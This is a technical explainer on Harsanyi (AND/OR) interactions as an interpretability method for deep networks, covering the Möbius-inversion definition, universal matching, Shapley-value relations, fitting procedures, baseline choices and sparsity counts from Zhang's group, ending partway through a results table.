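# Harsanyi interactions in deep networks: the AND-type decomposition, its sparsity and the evidence for it

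## What a Harsanyi interaction is and what is claimed about networks

Deep neural networks compute their outputs using millions or billions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why a particular input led to a particular output. Attribution methods try to explain an output by scoring how much each word of a sentence, or each patch of a photograph, contributed to it. But some contributions come from a combination of words rather than any single word. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, give the example "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner but neither word does on its own.

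A Harsanyi interaction is a number assigned to a set of input parts, such as words, image patches or table columns. It measures how much the joint presence of those parts adds to the network's output beyond what the smaller subsets already add. An input with n parts has 2^n subsets, and so 2^n of these numbers, which sum exactly to the output.

The Harsanyi interaction comes from game theory, and its use on neural networks is mostly the work of Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The group claims that a few dozen interactions out of a thousand or more are enough to reproduce what a trained network does with an input, that most of them involve only a few words or patches, and that they are the patterns the network has learned. Some of the results in this literature are algebra and hold for any function, while the rest are empirical findings about networks. Most of the difficulty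 in judging the work is telling the two apart.

### The network as a set function

The analysis covers one trained network and one input. The researcher divides the input into n *input variables*, which are units that can be kept or removed separately, such as words, phrases, image patches or table columns. N is the set of all n variables. The researcher also picks a single number to explain, the *scalar output*. For a classifier, this is usually the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to that class. For a language model, it is usually the log-odds of the next token (a word or piece of a word).

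Most networks cannot take an empty value in place of a word or a pixel, so the researcher replaces each removed variable with a *baseline value*, such as the average of a table column over the whole dataset or a fixed vector in place of a word's own vector. A *masked sample* is the input with the variables in some set S kept and all the others replaced by their baseline values, and v(S) is the network's scalar output on it. So v(N) is the ordinary output, and v(∅) is the output with everything masked. The choice of baseline affects all the numbers that follow.

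With ten variables there are 1,024 masked samples, and the researcher runs the network on each. The rest of the analysis uses only the resulting table of 2^n numbers, one per subset, which mathematicians call a set function. Game theorists use the same object to describe a cooperative game, where the variables are players and v(S) is what the coalition S can earn by itself.

Whether two variables interact also depends on the scale used for the network's output. Suppose the log-odds are 0 with both variables masked, 2 with either one kept, and 4 with both kept. On that scale the two effects simply add, so the pair's interaction is zero. Converted to probabilities, the same outputs are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the pair's interaction is −0.28 because the output with both kept is 0.28 lower than the two separate gains would predict.

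### The definition

For a set S of input variables, the Harsanyi interaction is

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

where |S| is the number of variables in S, also called the *order* of the interaction. The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, with alternating signs. For a single variable it comes to I({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of showing that variable alone. For a pair it is

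I({i,j}) = v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

which is the output with both variables kept, minus what each contributes alone, with the fully masked output added back because the two subtractions removed it twice. Larger sets follow the same bookkeeping.

Regrouping the pair formula as [v({i,j}) − v({j})] − [v({i}) − v(∅)] shows that the interaction is the effect of adding i when j is present minus the effect of adding i when j is absent. It is zero if j doesn't change that effect. The same relation holds at every order. For a set S and a variable k outside it, the interaction of S ∪ {k} equals the interaction of S when k is present minus the interaction of S when k is absent.

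A Harsanyi interaction I(S) is called an AND term because it is the weight on an AND gate that fires only if every variable in S is present. For example, a function that outputs c when all the variables in a set T are present, and 0 otherwise, has I(T) = c and I(S) = 0 for every other set S. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, by Ren, Li and colleagues, brought the idea to a wide audience at the 2023 CVPR computer-vision conference. It illustrates an AND term with the sentence "sit down and take it easy", in which the set {take, it, easy} has a weight of 2.0 towards the meaning "calm down". Masking any one of the three words removes the whole 2.0.

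Weights can be negative. If two words each raise the output by 1 when shown alone, and the two together also raise it by 1, their interaction is −1 because the words are redundant.

### A worked example

The example in this table has three variables, 1 = "green", 2 = "hand" and 3 = "is", and v is a language model's log-odds for a continuation that refers to a beginner. The outputs are invented, and the last column is calculated from them.

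| Variables kept | Output v | Calculation | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 − 3.5 − 1 − 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 − 0 | 0 |

The eight outputs reduce to three non-zero terms: 1 for "green", 0.5 for "hand" and 2 for the two together. The word "is" appears in none of them because adding it never changes v. Each output is the sum of the terms whose variables are all present. With "green" and "is" kept, only the term for "green" is included, so the output is 1. With all three words kept, the output is 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5.

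This is what people mean when they call such an explanation exact and short. Exactness is guaranteed, but the explanation is short here because the numbers I chose for the table describe a very simple function. If the bottom output were 0 instead of 3.5, a fourth term would appear, I({1,2,3}) = −3.5, and the explanation would still match the table exactly.

### Universal matching

The general statement is that for every subset S,

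Σ_{T⊆S} I(T) = v(S)

Zhang's group calls this *universal matching*, because it covers all 2^n masked samples at once. The proof is short. Put the definition of I(T) into the left-hand side and swap the order of the two sums, so that each output v(L) appears once with everything that multiplies it:

Σ_{T⊆S} Σ_{L⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|L|} v(L) = Σ_{L⊆S} v(L) · Σ_{L⊆T⊆S} (−1)^{|T|−|L|}

In the inner sum on the right, each set T between L and S consists of L plus some m of the |S|−|L| remaining variables, and there are "|S|−|L| choose m" ways to pick them. By the binomial theorem, the inner sum equals (1 − 1)^{|S|−|L|}. This is 0 when L is smaller than S and 1 when L = S, so every output except v(S) cancels.

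This is Möbius inversion, a standard tool in combinatorics, and I(S) is also called the Möbius coefficient. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022), written at Carnegie Mellon University, outside Zhang's group, states the same fact in terms of games. It says that any set function is a weighted sum of *unanimity games*, with the Möbius coefficients as weights. A unanimity game has value 1 when every member of a given coalition is present and 0 otherwise.

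The weights are also unique once the researcher has chosen v and decided to use only AND terms. The empty set's weight must equal v(∅). The weights for single variables can then be calculated, followed by those for pairs and larger sets, because each equation adds only one unknown. Ren and colleagues prove this by induction on the size of the set.

The proof doesn't depend on the outputs coming from a network. If a table of 1,024 entries is filled with random numbers, its interactions will still match every entry exactly, but few of them will be close to zero. The interaction of a set of k variables adds and subtracts 2^k entries, so if the entries are independent and have the same spread, its typical size is 2^(k/2) times that spread. For the full set of ten variables, the factor is 32. Interactions computed from random outputs are therefore typically largest at the highest orders.

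This makes one comparison in the 2023 paper easy to misread. As a measure of how faithfully each method extracts what the network encodes, Ren and colleagues report the average squared gap between v(S) and the sum of the terms inside S, for Harsanyi interactions and several rival explanations. On a five-layer network trained on a table of TV news data, the gap was 9.4 × 10⁻¹² for Harsanyi interactions and 125.5 for Shapley values, the standard way of giving each variable one number. But Harsanyi interactions sum to v(S) by definition, so their gap is only rounding error and would have been just as small for an untrained network. Shapley values provide only ten numbers to match 1,024 outputs, so they could not have produced a smaller gap.

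However, the decomposition is not guaranteed to be short, even for simple functions. For example, a rule that outputs 1 if at least one of ten words is present needs AND terms for all 1,023 non-empty subsets, with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. Later papers, including *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), therefore allow OR interactions as well as AND interactions.

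### What the Shapley value does with the same terms

The Shapley value is game theory's best-known rule for dividing a joint payoff. Players arrive one at a time, and each player's Shapley value is the amount it adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. In the worked example, "green" adds 1 if it arrives before "hand" and 3 if it arrives after, regardless of when "is" arrives. Each case covers half of the orders, so the Shapley value of "green" is 2. The same calculation gives "hand" 1.5 and "is" 0, and the three values sum to 3.5.

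Harsanyi interactions give the same answer with less work. "Green" keeps its own 1 and takes half of the 2 that it earns jointly with "hand". "Hand" keeps 0.5 and takes the other half. In general,

φ(i) = Σ_{S∋i} I(S)/|S|

where φ(i) is the Shapley value of variable i and the sum runs over all sets that contain it. The reason is that v is a sum of AND gates, and the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. In a single gate over T the members are interchangeable and outsiders add nothing, so each member gets an equal share of the weight.

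The division loses information. A function in which "green" adds 2 and "hand" adds 1.5, with no interaction, has the same Shapley values as the worked example, so someone who sees only (2, 1.5, 0) can't tell whether the two words interact.

Several other indices are designed to keep some of this information by scoring small groups as well as single variables. All of them redistribute the same Harsanyi terms. The Shapley interaction index treats a group as one player and shares each larger term between that player and the other variables involved. The Shapley-Taylor index has a maximum order k. Groups smaller than k keep their own Harsanyi interaction, and groups of exactly k variables also receive shares of the larger terms. Faith-Shap, proposed by Tsai and colleagues, chooses the scores up to a maximum order ℓ that best approximate v over all subsets, under a particular weighting. Each score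 is the group's Harsanyi term plus a correction for the larger sets that contain the group. The worked example has no nonzero terms above order two, so with a maximum order of two both Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap return 1, 0.5 and 2 unchanged.

When a game has higher-order terms, the indices can disagree even about sign. Tsai and colleagues discuss a game with eleven workers, in which a single worker earns nothing and a team of s ≥ 2 workers earns s minus a small penalty p for every pair in the team. Intuitively, the workers get slightly in each other's way, and with p = 0.1 Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091 and each individual 0.95. The Harsanyi formula instead gives each pair 2 − p = +1.9, because two workers can do a task that neither can do alone. It then gives each trio −3, each quartet +4, and so on up to −11 for the full team. Only twelve of the 2,048 possible terms are zero.

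Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions, because I({i,j}) depends only on what happens when all other players are absent. Tsai and colleagues criticize the Shapley-Taylor index on these grounds, since its scores below the maximum order ignore how a group behaves when other players are present. Those lower-order scores are exactly the Harsanyi interactions, so the same criticism applies to them. For a network, a researcher computes the interaction between two words from inputs in which every other variable is masked, and such inputs may look nothing like the training data.

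### From bargaining to networks

The economist John Harsanyi studied how people in a group divide what they can gain by cooperating. In his model, as Besner describes it, each player belongs at once to every coalition that could include them (Harsanyi's word was "syndicate"), and each coalition guarantees a payment for its members to share, called the *Harsanyi dividend*. Game theorists usually cite Harsanyi (1963), *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, for the idea, though Dehez (2017), in *On Harsanyi dividends and asymmetric values*, traces it to a 1959 paper. Dehez also notes that Lloyd Shapley had already used the same decomposition to prove that the Shapley value is unique.

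Ren and colleagues applied the Harsanyi dividend to networks by replacing the players with input variables and the payoff with the network's log-odds. They renamed the dividend the "causal effect" of an "interactive concept" and called the full set of AND terms a "causal graph". They point out that "causal" refers only to how the network's input affects its output, which need not match any cause and effect in the world that the data describe.

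Each decomposition applies to only one input. The patches that show a cat's head in one photograph may show the side of a bus in another, and Ren and colleagues expect the same set of patches to have a sizeable interaction in the first photograph and almost none in the second. Universal matching also holds only for the 2^n masked versions of one input, not for other sentences or pictures.

### Three claims about trained networks

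Ren and colleagues built on the old algebra by observing that, in various trained networks, a few interactions were large in absolute size and the rest were close to zero. They reported that 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate the outputs of most networks. The claim that only a small share of the possible interactions is salient is called *sparsity*. The threshold for "salient" varies from paper to paper. Li and Zhang count an interaction if its absolute effect exceeds 5% of the largest one on the same input. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, set the threshold at 2% of the average distance between the output on the full input and the output with everything masked. A count of salient interactions means little unless it comes with the threshold and a check that those interactions alone still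 reproduce v on the masked samples.

A separate claim is that the salient interactions are mostly of *low order*, meaning that they involve single variables or small groups. People often confuse this with sparsity, but a function can have either property without the other. A function with one AND gate over ten variables has a single interaction, which is of order ten. A function in which every pair out of ten variables interacts, and no larger group does, has only low-order interactions but 45 pair terms. Zhang and colleagues report that interactions of medium and high order grow stronger while a network overfits, that is, while it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Low order is therefore at most a tendency of networks that aren't overfitted, and a network's architecture does not enforce it.

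The most ambitious claim is that these interactions are what the network *encodes*. Li and Zhang, both members of the group, recognized early that a formula whose terms always add up to the output might be "just a mathematical transformation", unrelated to anything the network has learned. They proposed four requirements for real concepts: each input should have only a few, the same ones should appear on different inputs of the same category, they should also appear in different networks trained for the same task, and each should push the classification in a consistent direction. They found this pattern on most of the tasks they tried, but said they could not prove it had to occur.

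These requirements can fail, so they are better evidence than universal matching, but they are still requirements on outputs. I(S) is a fixed sum of values of v, so two networks that respond in nearly the same way to every masked version of an input will have nearly the same low-order interactions, however differently they work inside. A test by Ren and colleagues has the same limit. They trained two networks to imitate functions built from known AND and OR rules, then compared the strongest interactions with the true rules. The overlap was 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index. So the Harsanyi terms recover AND structure when the function has it, but the networks had learned to output that function, and any other system that produced the same outputs would give the same test result.

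AND terms are one of several ways to rewrite a set function exactly. Another is the Fourier expansion, which uses parity functions that depend on whether the number of variables kept from a given set is odd or even. A function that has few terms in one expansion can have very many in the other. If a network's outputs need only thirty AND terms, that is a fact about the outputs, and it doesn't show that anything inside the network computes those thirty ANDs.

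Zhang, Ren and Lou write that one can regard AND and OR interactions as "primitive inference patterns encoded by" the network, and they locate these patterns in the network as a whole, not in particular neurons or circuits. But later in the same paper they grant that these interactions are not the only possible representation, and that their method projects whatever patterns the network has onto the space of interactions. The later position is much easier to defend. Under it, the sparsity and low order are still findings about what networks output, but how networks produce those outputs remains an open question.

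## How interactions are extracted from a trained network

To fill in the table of outputs v(S) for a real network, a researcher must decide what counts as a variable, which output to explain and what to put in place of a missing variable. Recent papers from Zhang's group also use an optimizer to search for a sparse set of AND and OR terms that still fits the table. All of these choices change the extracted interactions, and several make the result sparser.

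### Choosing the variables and the output

The number of masked samples doubles with every extra variable. Thirteen variables require 8,192 runs of the network, and twenty-five would require more than 33 million. Studies that compute every interaction therefore use about 8 to 13 variables per input. Inputs with hundreds of variables need methods that run the network on only a sample of the masks.

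A photograph or a paragraph has far more than thirteen parts, so researchers have to merge some and leave others out. The table gives the settings that Zhang and colleagues used in 2026 for image classifiers, language models and PointNet, a network that recognizes objects from points in 3D space.

| | Images | Text | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per category | 100 sentences on varied topics | 100 motorbikes |
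| Variables | 10 blocks of a 5 × 5 grid | 10 words or phrases, chosen by hand | 9 labeled parts, such as seat and front wheel |
| How they mask a variable | Replace its feature values with a fixed vector | Replace its tokens' vectors with a baseline vector | Move its points to the center of the cloud |
| Output v | Log-odds of the true category | Log-odds of the predicted next token | Log-odds of the true category |

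For images, they do not mask pixels. The first few layers of the network turn the photograph into a grid of feature values, and Zhang and colleagues trim the edges of this grid and divide the rest into 5 × 5 blocks. The ten blocks with the highest average activation become the variables. The other fifteen stay in place in every masked sample, so v(∅) is the output for a photograph that has lost its ten most active blocks, and not for a blank picture. (For a separate test that had to cover the whole grid, they merged neighboring blocks into 13 variables.)

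Leaving blocks out of the analysis can lower the order of the extracted interactions. Suppose a network responds only when blocks A and B are both visible, and A is one of the ten variables but B is not. B is present in every masked sample, so the response appears whenever A is kept, and the calculation attributes it to A alone, as an interaction of order one instead of order two.

Merging has a similar effect on text. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives "raining cats and dogs" as an example of an AND interaction over four words. If a researcher had treated the whole idiom as a single variable, its effect would have order one. So any finding that most interactions are of low order depends on which units the researcher chose.

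### From outputs to interactions

Once the table of outputs is complete, computing the AND terms takes little computation. For each variable in turn, the program subtracts each entry where that variable is masked from the matching entry where it is kept. With ten variables, ten passes of 512 subtractions each turn the table of outputs into the table of interactions. Applying the definition directly would require adding up 59,049 entries.

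The researcher then sets a threshold for how strong an interaction must be to count as salient. The two rules described earlier, 5% of the strongest effect on the same input and 2% of the average change in output, can give quite different numbers of salient interactions. Suppose the output changes by 10, which is also the average change, and the strongest interaction is 20, which can happen when large positive and negative effects cancel. The first threshold is then 1.0 and the second is 0.2.

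Dropping the weak terms breaks the exact match. Each one is small, but there may be hundreds of them, and their sum can be much larger than the threshold. Ren and colleagues, in their 2023 CVPR paper, handle this by removing terms one at a time, each time choosing the term whose loss adds least to the total squared error over all masked samples. They then report how much of the output the surviving terms explain:

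R = Σ|I(S)| / (Σ|I(S)| + |Δ|)

where both sums run over the surviving terms and Δ is the part of v(N) that those terms fail to reproduce. For two sentences in the paper, R is 95.8% and 99.1%. This is a generous measure. Take an output of 2 and two surviving terms of +10 and −9. The terms add up to 1, which is half of the output, but R is 19/20, or 95%. It also checks only the complete input. Comparing the shortened explanation with v on every masked sample is a harder test, and Zhang and colleagues do this in their 2026 paper, although they add a fitted constant to make up for some of what the missing terms contributed.

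### OR interactions

AND terms poorly describe words that can stand in for each other. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make the review negative, so the effect disappears only if both are masked. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes OR terms as capturing redundant or substitutable evidence.

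An OR gate over k variables stays silent only if all of them are absent. Writing x_i = 1 when variable i is present and 0 when it is masked, the gate is

OR(x_1, …, x_k) = 1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2)…(1 − x_k)

Multiplying out the brackets gives one product for each non-empty subset of the k variables. Products of an odd number of variables have weight +1 and products of an even number have weight −1. Each product is an AND gate, so a single OR turns into 2^k − 1 AND terms, all of absolute size one. For "boring" and "disappointing" the three terms are x_1 + x_2 − x_1x_2. The same expansion produces the 1,023 AND terms for a rule over ten words, and Li and Zhang avoid it by adding a second type of term. They define the OR interaction of a non-empty set S as

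I_or(S) = −Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(N∖L)

where N∖L is the full set with the variables in L masked. The OR interaction of the empty set is v(∅). These terms also match every output exactly:

v(T) = v(∅) + Σ_{S∩T≠∅} I_or(S)

The sum runs over all sets S that share at least one variable with T, because those are the OR gates that fire.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) and *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) both derive the exactness of OR interactions from the earlier result for AND interactions. They swap the two states of each variable, so that the baseline value counts as "present" and the original value as "masked". An OR interaction then becomes an ordinary AND interaction with its sign reversed, so the earlier result applies. By the same symmetry, OR terms represent AND gates inefficiently, and an AND gate over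 k variables needs 2^k − 1 OR gates.

AND and OR terms are computed from different masked samples. For a single variable i, the AND term is v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of showing i when all other variables are hidden. The OR term is v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the effect of showing i when all other variables are visible. Low-order AND terms therefore use nearly empty inputs, while low-order OR terms use nearly complete ones, which more closely resemble the network's training data.

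### Fitting AND and OR terms together

To use both kinds in one explanation, Li and Zhang split each output into two parts, v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S), then compute AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second. They write the split as

v_and(S) = ½v(S) + γ(S)

v_or(S) = ½v(S) − γ(S)

with a free number γ(S) for each masked sample. Whatever values the γ(S) take, the two parts add up to v(S), so the terms still reproduce the whole table. There are 2,048 weights to match 1,024 outputs when n = 10, and infinitely many explanations are exact.

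An optimizer picks one of them by making the sum of the absolute effects as small as possible. Counting the non-zero terms would be a more direct measure of length, but searching for the smallest count is usually infeasible. Minimizing absolute values is the standard substitute (statisticians know it as the LASSO), and it tends to push weak terms to exactly zero. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used in 2026, the problem is

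minimize Σ_S |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|, subject to |h(S) − v(S)| ≤ ε for every S

where h(S) is the sum of the AND and OR terms that fire on the masked sample. They set ε to 2% of the average change in output, so the same number serves as the permitted error and as the threshold for salience. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* uses the same half-and-half split, but leaves the empty set out of the sum.

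Chen and colleagues show what the fit is for with a small Boolean function:

f = x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + (x_4 or x_5)

With both AND and OR terms, f needs three AND terms and one OR term. With AND terms alone, the OR term becomes x_4 + x_5 − x_4x_5, which raises the total to six terms. Every weight has absolute value one, so the absolute weights sum to 4 in the first case and 6 in the second, and the optimizer selects the shorter explanation.

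In other cases, different explanations have the same absolute sum, so it can't be used to choose between them. Consider a function that adds 1 for each of two words present. One exact explanation has two single-word terms and no interaction. Another has an AND gate and an OR gate over the pair, which together also give 0 with neither word, 1 with either and 2 with both. Both explanations have two terms and an absolute sum of 2. More generally, every gate fires on the complete input, so the weights of the non-empty sets must add up to v(N) − v(∅). If all the weights are positive, their absolute sum equals that difference, which is the smallest sum any exact explanation can have. All exact explanations with only positive weights therefore have the same minimum sum, however many terms they contain.

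Chen and colleagues tested this on BERT, a 2018 language model, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They ran the fit twice on the same sentence with different starting values for γ and kept the 100 strongest interactions of each kind from each run. Only 21% of them overlapped. They attribute this to separate local minima with similar values, but the sum of absolute effects is a convex function of γ, so any local minimum is also a global one. The two runs must have either reached different solutions with the same value or stopped before they reached the minimum. In both cases, the AND-OR interactions extracted from a network depend partly on where the optimizer started.

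Their remedy is to fit several networks at once. For each set of variables, the main part of the objective counts only the largest effect among the networks, so an interaction that all of them share adds little more to the objective than one found in a single network. A smaller penalty on all effects keeps the optimizer from splitting strong interactions into many weak ones. The resulting lists are more stable, and the networks share more interactions. But because the objective rewards agreement, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between networks fitted separately.

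The AND-OR fit also departs from the group's earlier approach. In the CVPR paper, Ren and colleagues removed some Harsanyi terms but never altered any. They declined to optimize the weights directly because weights found that way "usually lack sufficient support for their physical meanings". In the AND-OR fit, each term is still an alternating sum of outputs, but those outputs are v_and and v_or, which the optimizer constructs and neither of which can be observed by running the network.

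### Removing small noise

High-order interactions are sensitive to noise in the network's outputs. Chen and colleagues prove that if each output has independent noise with variance σ², an interaction of order k has noise with variance 2^k σ². Random outputs produce their largest interactions at the highest orders for the same reason.

To solve this, the group lets the optimizer adjust each output slightly before computing the interactions. The permitted adjustment is a percentage of |v(N) − v(∅)| that varies by paper. Li and Zhang suggest 5%, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* uses 4%, and Chen and colleagues and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) both use 2%.

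A 2% adjustment has little effect on the outputs but can change an interaction greatly, because an interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs and the adjustments can all push in the same direction. These adjustments can shift a pair interaction by up to 8% of the total change in output. The limit rises to 64% for order five and to more than 20 times the total change for order ten. The optimizer can therefore delete a very large high-order term while barely altering the outputs used to compute it.

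There is a good reason for this step. If a term disappears when the outputs move by 2%, the outputs never determined it well, and reporting it would be reporting noise. However, the step suppresses high-order interactions much more than low-order ones, so when a paper finds few high-order interactions afterward, the finding covers only those that the adjustment couldn't remove.

### What stands in for a missing variable

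A bad choice of baseline values produces interactions of its own. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, work through a case with two variables p and q:

f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), with x_p = 3 and x_q = 4

Setting x_p to 2 or x_q to 3 switches the product off, so these are the natural baseline values. With them, the function has a single interaction, of size w, between p and q. If the researcher uses 1 as the baseline for both variables, the same function and the same input give four terms:

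| Set | Natural baselines (2 and 3) | Baselines of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 2w |
| p | 0 | −4w |
| q | 0 | −3w |
| p, q | w | 6w |

Both columns add up to w, as they must, but in the second column the pair interaction is six times too large and each variable has a strong negative effect. The Shapley values change from w/2 each to −w for p and 0 for q. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that for a product of this kind, m wrong baselines can turn one interaction into as many as 2^m, and all the extra ones are of lower order. Low-order terms can therefore be artifacts of a high-order pattern that the baselines did not deactivate.

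One study concludes that the best baseline values are the ones that leave the fewest salient interactions. Searching for these values directly takes too much computation for large inputs, so the method instead adjusts the baselines to reduce quantities built from low-order effects. On 100 generated functions with known baselines of 0 or 1, the learned value was closer to the correct baseline than to the incorrect one for about 98% of variables. On a set of functions from earlier work, the figure was between 87% and 92%.

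Because the right baseline for an image is unknown, Ren, Zhou and colleagues instead measured how much interaction strength remained after masking, relative to the original image and after subtracting the level found in white noise. Lower values are better. They used 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 small color photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
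| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean of the dataset | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values drawn to fit the visible part | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Replacing parts of a digit image with zeros increased the interaction strength, presumably because the replaced squares created new shapes. The low scores for learned baselines are partly to be expected, since the learning procedure is designed to reduce much the same quantity.

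Ren and colleagues apply the idea to tabular data in the CVPR paper. They start each baseline at the column's mean and let the optimizer move it within a small range. On a five-layer network trained on TV news data, the learned baselines usually produced fewer strong interactions than the means did. The explanation is exact for any choice of baseline, because universal matching holds for any table of outputs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the network. If a researcher chooses the baseline to make the interactions sparse, some of the sparsity results from that choice.

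Even a well-chosen baseline produces inputs unlike those the network was trained on. This can distort the network's predictions, an effect called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier whose prediction shifted towards "healthy" when unimportant regions of a scan were masked, even when the tumor was still visible.

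Suppose the bias depends only on how many variables are visible, adding ck² to the output when k are visible. Then every single-variable term gains c and every pair gains 2c, whatever the image contains. With ten variables, the masking alone produces 45 pair interactions. A bias proportional to k would add the same amount to every single-variable term and would not change the pairs. Some low-order interactions may therefore describe the network's reaction to masks and have little to do with the content of the input.

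One alternative to a fixed baseline is to average the model's output over possible values of the removed feature. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025), which comes from outside Zhang's group, compares the baseline method with two such averages, one over values drawn from the whole dataset and one over values that are plausible given the features still visible. Enouen and Liu prefer the second average because the other two methods test the model on unrealistic combinations of features, and so overemphasize its algebra at the expense of the statistics of the data. Changing the method changes only the table v, and the alternating sum stays the same.

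But plausible replacements can produce an interaction that is not in the model's formula. Suppose a model reads only its first input and ignores the second, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. Both are 1 in this example, and their average is 0. When the first input is hidden, its replacement must match the visible second input, so the averaged output is still 1. The output is therefore 0 with nothing visible and 1 in the other three cases, which gives an interaction of −1 between the two inputs. A fixed baseline of 0 gives no interaction, which correctly describes the model's formula, but computing it requires running the model on the pair (1, 0), which never occurs. Zhang's group chooses to describe the formula and accepts unrealistic inputs, while Enouen and Liu make the opposite choice.

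### How much of the sparsity the procedure creates

Several steps in this procedure directly encourage sparsity. The optimizer minimizes the total effect, can adjust the outputs to remove unwanted terms, and in some papers also tunes the baselines, so one could object that the sparse result is built in. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is designed to encourage sparsity, but treat whether the fitted interactions are actually sparse as an open question.

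The fitted terms must still reproduce the table of outputs, which for n = 10 means matching 1,024 outputs to within ε. A short list of terms can't do this for most tables. If the outputs were random numbers, an exact fit would need 1,024 non-zero weights (including the constant), even with a free choice among all the AND and OR gates. A tolerance of 2% would reduce that number, but not to a few dozen. So when a few dozen terms do match a network's outputs, the outputs must have some regularity that random numbers lack. Ren and colleagues had also reported sparse effects with AND terms alone.

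I think this reply answers the strong form of the objection, that the procedure would find sparse interactions in anything, but a weaker form remains. Random numbers are a very weak control, because almost any smooth function of the masks is more regular than they are. A better control would be an untrained network of the same design, fitted in the same way with the same tolerance and threshold. If the trained network needed far fewer terms, the difference would have to come from training.

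Matching the table also doesn't determine which terms are right. Chen and colleagues extracted two BERT explanations with a procedure that guarantees a close match, yet the two shared only 21% of their strongest interactions. The number of terms that a network needs may be a fairly stable property of its outputs even when the terms themselves vary.

### Tests on functions with known interactions

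For a function that someone has written down, there is a correct answer to compare with. The overlap test that Ren and colleagues ran on two trained networks also covered functions given directly as formulas. One of these is

y = x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6

where each variable is 0 or 1. For an input of all ones, the true interactions are the three products. They took as many of the strongest extracted interactions as there were true ones, then divided the number of sets that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on either. A score of 1 means that the lists are identical. With three true interactions, a single mistake lowers the score to 0.5.

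| What they tested | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | Shapley-Taylor, order 3 | Harsanyi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and products of variables | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Functions from the baseline study | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Five-layer network trained on AND-OR functions | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| The same network with skip connections | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

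The first row is a check that the code works. A sum of products of 0/1 variables is already a sum of AND gates, and the Harsanyi decomposition is unique, so it has to return those gates. The Shapley-Taylor index can't list {3, 4, 5} because, with a maximum order of two, it gives no score to groups of three.

The results for trained networks are informative because a network only approximates the function it learned, and small errors in its outputs could have produced spurious interactions stronger than the true ones. The scores in the last two rows mean that this rarely happened. The test is still easy in that the correct baseline is obvious, since setting a variable to 0 in the example function removes every product that contains it. The correct baseline isn't obvious for photographs and sentences, and a good score here doesn't show that the method works with a poor one.

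The same paper also compares methods by "unfaithfulness", which measures how far each method's effects are from adding up to v(S). This comparison adds nothing to the evidence, because universal matching guarantees Harsanyi interactions a score near zero. The other methods score badly because they are not designed to add up to v(S) on every masked sample. In the worked example with "green" and "hand", the Shapley value of "green" is 2, but the output with only "green" visible is 1. This counts as an error of 1 on that masked sample, although the Shapley value is correct by its own definition. For Harsanyi interactions, the score is informative only after the researcher discards some of them.

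## How many interactions matter: counts in trained networks

Universal matching doesn't determine how many terms are large, or how well the large ones alone match the network's output, so researchers have to measure both. Zhang's group has published counts since 2023, for networks ranging from small classifiers for tabular data to language models with 14 billion parameters.

### The first counts

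Ren and colleagues plotted the size of every AND term, from largest to smallest, for eight networks and marked on each curve where the salient terms end. The main text gives no numerical rule for placing the mark.

| Network | Task | Variables | Possible terms | Salient terms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | Census income | 12 | 4,096 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Five-layer, skip connections | Census income | 12 | 4,096 | 16 | 0.4% |
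| Five-layer network | TV news | 10 | 1,024 | 60 | 5.9% |
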